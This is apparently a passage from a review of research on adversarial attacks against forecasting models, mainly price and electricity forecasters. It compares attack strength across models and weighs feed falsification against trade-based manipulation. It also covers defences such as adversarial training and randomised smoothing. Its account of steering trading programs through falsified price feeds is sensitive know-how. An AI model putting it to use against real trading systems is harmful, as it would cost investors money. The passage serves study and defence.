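| TimeGPT | 1% | 3% | 12% | 51% |
| iTransformer | −1% | 4% | 10% | 18% |
| TimesNet | 0% | 5% | 6% | 5% |

Both the attack and the noise hurt exchange-rate forecasts more than transformer forecasts, probably because the 2% budget is larger relative to the rates' normal movements. If a rate typically moves by 0.6% a day, 2% is more than three times the daily move, while 2% of a transformer reading is probably small compared with its hourly swings.

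The attack would have raised the error of a forecast that repeats the last exchange rate by about the same percentage as it did for most of the forecasters tested. With daily moves of 0.6%, that forecast's mean squared error over 48 days is 0.36 × 24.5 (the average number of days ahead), or 8.8 squared percentage points. Falsifying the last rate by 2% adds 4, an increase of 45%. The attack raised the squared error of six of the eight forecasters by 38% to 70%, TimesNet's by 11% and TimeGPT's by 126%, so only TimeGPT looks clearly more fragile than a forecast that repeats the last rate.

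Small differences in these results mean little. On the second set of transformer readings, random noise lowered GPT-3.5's error by 8%, probably by chance. The study also doesn't report directional accuracy, so its results don't show how often the attack would have reversed a currency trade.

In 2025, Xiao and colleagues found the opposite ranking. Altering a single value per window harmed electricity and temperature forecasts far more than financial ones. Which kind of series is easier to attack depends on how large the allowed change is relative to the series' ordinary moves and on how many values the attacker may alter.

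### The case for carrying over

An LSTM applies the same equations to a scaled share price as to a scaled electricity reading, so changing the data will not remove a weakness that comes from the equations. In tests on household power, daily share prices, order books and one-minute prices, perturbations computed on one network also worked against others, which is consistent with this view.

Zhang and colleagues found that the most recent inputs matter most on benchmark data, and this carries over to prices. When Yachou and colleagues estimated how much each past day contributed to an LSTM's forecasts of Apple's share price, the latest 10 to 15 days had the most influence.

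The best evidence comes from Nehemya and colleagues and from Dang-Nhu and colleagues, whose attackers steered price forecasts without knowing the outcome, using changes smaller than an ordinary price move. Knowing the outcome is therefore not the only reason attacks on prices succeed.

Another lesson that carries over to prices is that testing with gradient attacks alone can underestimate a model's vulnerability. A gradient attack made Goldblum and colleagues' LSTM look more robust than it was. Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap in TimeMoE, a large forecaster that routes each input through a few of its many subnetworks. On readings from electrical transformers, the gradient attack PGD raised TimeMoE's error by an average of 20%, while a random search that only queried the model raised it by 80%.

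The size of the damage, however, differs between models even on the same data. In the same PGD test, the error of another large forecaster, TimesFM, rose more than thirtyfold. Su and colleagues used a smaller limit on perturbation size and time-consistent perturbations, and raised the squared errors of four networks by 8% to 14% on similar readings. The percentage increase in one LSTM's error on power data is therefore a poor guide to what an attack would do to another model on prices.

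Window length may affect robustness more than what the data measure. When Zhang and colleagues extended the input from 128 to 512 values, forecasts on clean data improved, but the error under PGD grew more than sevenfold when the attacker could alter half the values. If price models behave the same way, a short window would make them more robust with little loss of accuracy, because returns from many months ago carry little information about tomorrow's.

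### The case against

A power company that plans for too little demand has to buy electricity at short notice, so a wrong forecast costs it money whatever caused the error, but a wrong price forecast may cost almost nothing. If tomorrow's return is close to unpredictable, a program that buys a share because of a false forecast still pays a fair price on average. The expected loss is just the trading cost, such as the 0.1% that Spulbăr and Ene charge for buying and selling again. The loss is larger if the model had real skill and the attack reverses it, or if the attacker first pushes up the actual price and then sells to the victim.

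Moving an actual price requires expensive trades, whereas a hacker can falsify a meter reading without buying any electricity. By a common rule of thumb, trading a fraction q of a day's volume moves a price by about the daily volatility times √q. For a share with a daily volatility of 1%, a move of 0.025%, the size of Nehemya and colleagues' perturbation, requires trading about 0.06% of the day's volume. A move of 2%, the largest perturbation Luszczynski allows, would require four times the day's volume. The attacker also has to hit a particular price at each step of the pattern while other traders respond to every order.

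Those responses can also change the price that the programs predict, whereas false meter readings barely change tomorrow's demand for electricity.

These objections are strong for attacks made through trading but much weaker for attacks on a data feed. Falsifying a price in a feed is no harder than falsifying a meter reading, and the real market need not move until the victim trades. The objection about fair purchases still applies to the victim's average loss, but not to an attacker who wants a particular trade at a particular moment.

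A weak signal can even make such trades easier to trigger. Spulbăr and Ene's program bought Rheinmetall shares only when the forecast return was above 0.22%. With forecasts that vary by 0.1 points around zero, as in the example above, a program with this threshold would buy on 1.4% of days. If an attacker raised every forecast by 0.2 points, the program would buy on 42% of days, while the RMSE would rise by less than 1%.

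### How much data robustness takes

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved that a task can be easy to learn but need much more data to learn robustly. In a simple version of their model, each example has d inputs and belongs to one of two classes. Each input has a mean of +1 or −1 in one class and the opposite mean in the other. Random noise with standard deviation σ is added to each input. A classifier can estimate the pattern of signs by averaging the training examples in each class.

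With 10,000 inputs and noise of σ = 5, a classifier trained on a single example is more than 99.99% accurate on clean data because it combines weak evidence from all the inputs. But an attacker who changes every input by 0.5 makes it wrong almost every time, because the weights it learned from that one example are mostly noise and the attacker can exploit them all. With ten training examples, much of the noise averages out, and accuracy under the same attack rises to 99.6%.

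In the theorem, one example is enough for clean accuracy regardless of d, but the number needed for robustness grows roughly with √d. In a second model, with binary inputs, a simple rounding step removes this gap.

A price window is a mild case by this measure, since √60 is about 8 and √10,000 is 100. The greater difficulty is that the theorem assumes that the clean task is easy, and predicting returns is not easy. It takes about 2,400 independent trading days, or nine and a half years, to distinguish a directional accuracy of 52% from a coin toss at the 95% level. Spulbăr and Ene trained on 756 days at a time, and the standard error of directional accuracy over that many days is 1.8 percentage points.

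Judging a defence takes even longer. Suppose the defended and undefended models disagree on 20% of days, and the defence changes directional accuracy by one point. Detecting that change takes about 7,700 trading days, or 30 years, and the market will not behave the same way throughout. Pooling data from hundreds of shares helps, but less than it would if the shares moved independently, because they tend to move together.

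Settings chosen on short samples can also work less well on later data. Spulbăr and Ene chose their trading threshold using the first half of the test period. For BAE Systems, the strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 1.89 in that half, compared with 1.12 for holding the shares. In the second half, the ratios were 1.05 and 0.94, and the strategy returned 22%, while holding the shares returned 38%. Adversarial training adds more settings to choose, such as the perturbation budget.

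Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani identified a limit that no amount of data removes, in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (2020). Take a linear model with weights w and independent normal inputs, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1. Under an L2 budget of ε, the mean squared error is

v + 1.6 · ε‖w‖ · √v + ε²‖w‖²

where v is the clean mean squared error. This is the earlier formula for an attacker who knows the outcome, with a shift of ε‖w‖. Smaller weights reduce the attacker's influence at the cost of clean accuracy, so no single set of weights minimises both errors.

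The weights that minimise this expression are all zero once ε exceeds 1.25 times the correlation between the best clean forecast and the outcome. Above that limit, the most robust linear forecast is a constant that ignores the inputs. In the benchmark example the correlation is 0.995, so a constant is the best choice only if the attacker can move the inputs by a total of about 1.25 standard deviations. For the daily returns the correlation is only 0.067, so the limit is 0.084 standard deviations, which is a change of about 0.016 percentage points in each return when spread over 60 returns.

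The middle term of the formula appears only because the attacker knows the outcome. Without it, the best weights are the clean ones divided by 1 + ε², which makes them less than 1% smaller at ε = 0.084. Standard adversarial training computes perturbations from the true outcomes, so on returns it may lead a model to ignore its inputs as a defence against an attacker who already knows tomorrow's price. Choosing perturbations that move the forecast away from its clean value, rather than from the true outcome, avoids this.

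### What smoothing noise does to a weak signal

When randomised smoothing is applied to price levels, the noise it adds can easily hide the predicted price change. Suppose a share trades at $100, the noise added to each price has a standard deviation of $10, and the model roughly repeats the last price. With 100 noisy copies, the average forecast has a standard error of $1. A predicted rise of 0.1% is only $0.10, so the predicted direction depends mostly on sampling error. Even with 10,000 copies, the standard error is $0.10, as large as the predicted rise.

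Returns are easier to smooth. Adding noise of 1.5 points, the size of a typical return, moves the linear model's forecast by about 0.1 points per copy, and averaging 100 copies reduces the standard error to 0.01. But smoothing doesn't protect a linear model, because its average forecast is the same as its forecast without noise, and an attacker can move both equally far.

Smoothing changes a nonlinear model's forecasts and sometimes weakens the pattern that made the model useful. Suppose a model predicts +0.1% after any rise and −0.1% after any fall. After a rise of 0.5%, the same noise turns the rise into a fall in 37% of the copies, and the average forecast shrinks to 0.026%. The forecast is still positive, but a program that trades only on larger forecasts would not act on it.

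Training on noisy inputs also weakens the forecast's response to its inputs. For a linear model, it is equivalent to ridge regression, which penalises large weights, and noise as large as the returns halves the weights. The predicted directions stay the same, and the forecast becomes half as sensitive to false prices but also half as large, so an attacker can still reverse its sign with the same false prices.

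### Attacks in calm and turbulent markets

Few studies test robustness under different market conditions. *Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress* (Baviskar, 2025) compared the effects of the same attack in calm and stressed periods, identified using the VIX, an index of the volatility investors expect in US shares. The study used an ensemble of decision trees to predict loan defaults, not an LSTM to predict prices.

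The main measure was the AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen defaulting loan as riskier than a randomly chosen repaid one. Under attack, it fell from 1.00 to 0.955 in calm periods and to 0.912 in stressed ones. The drop was 1.97 times as large under stress, so Baviskar concludes that stress nearly doubles the effect of an attack. But two other measures worsened more in calm periods. Accuracy fell by 40 points, against 38 under stress, and the estimated loss per loan rose by 213%, against 198%.

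The experiment has other problems. A perfect AUROC is implausible for loan defaults and suggests that the inputs included information recorded after the outcome. Baviskar also trained a separate model for each condition, on samples of different sizes, so the difference may come from the models rather than the economy. The attack estimated gradients by changing each input by 0.0001. A decision tree's output changes in steps, so a change that small usually has no effect, which makes the estimated gradient zero. A stronger attack might reverse the ranking.

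The opposite result is plausible for prices, because a fixed perturbation budget is smaller relative to ordinary price moves when volatility is high. Nehemya and colleagues' fixed adversarial pattern was least effective in a high-volatility week.

Wu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation for Non-stationary Time Series*, studied drift without an attacker. They trained a convolutional network, then adapted it to recent inputs while keeping most of its weights fixed. One method recalculated the averages and variances that the network uses to rescale its internal values. The other used gradient steps to adjust the scale and offset applied after that rescaling.

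The gradient method reduced later errors on transformer readings with artificial gradual drift, but it was less reliable on prices. Between 2020 and 2025, it lowered directional accuracy on QQQ, a fund of large Nasdaq companies, from 50.3% to 46.3%, while the simpler method raised it to 52.5%. On SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, the gradient method had the best directional accuracy, 51.2%, but its forecast losses were significantly higher than with no adaptation.

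If a model adapts to recent data, an attacker can also interfere with what it learns. Wu and colleagues' gradient method learns from the latest 64 windows, so false prices in those windows could change the network's parameters as well as its inputs. Wu and colleagues did not test this. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of trustworthy AI in finance, lists adaptation to changing conditions and whether results hold across models among the open questions for research on such attacks.
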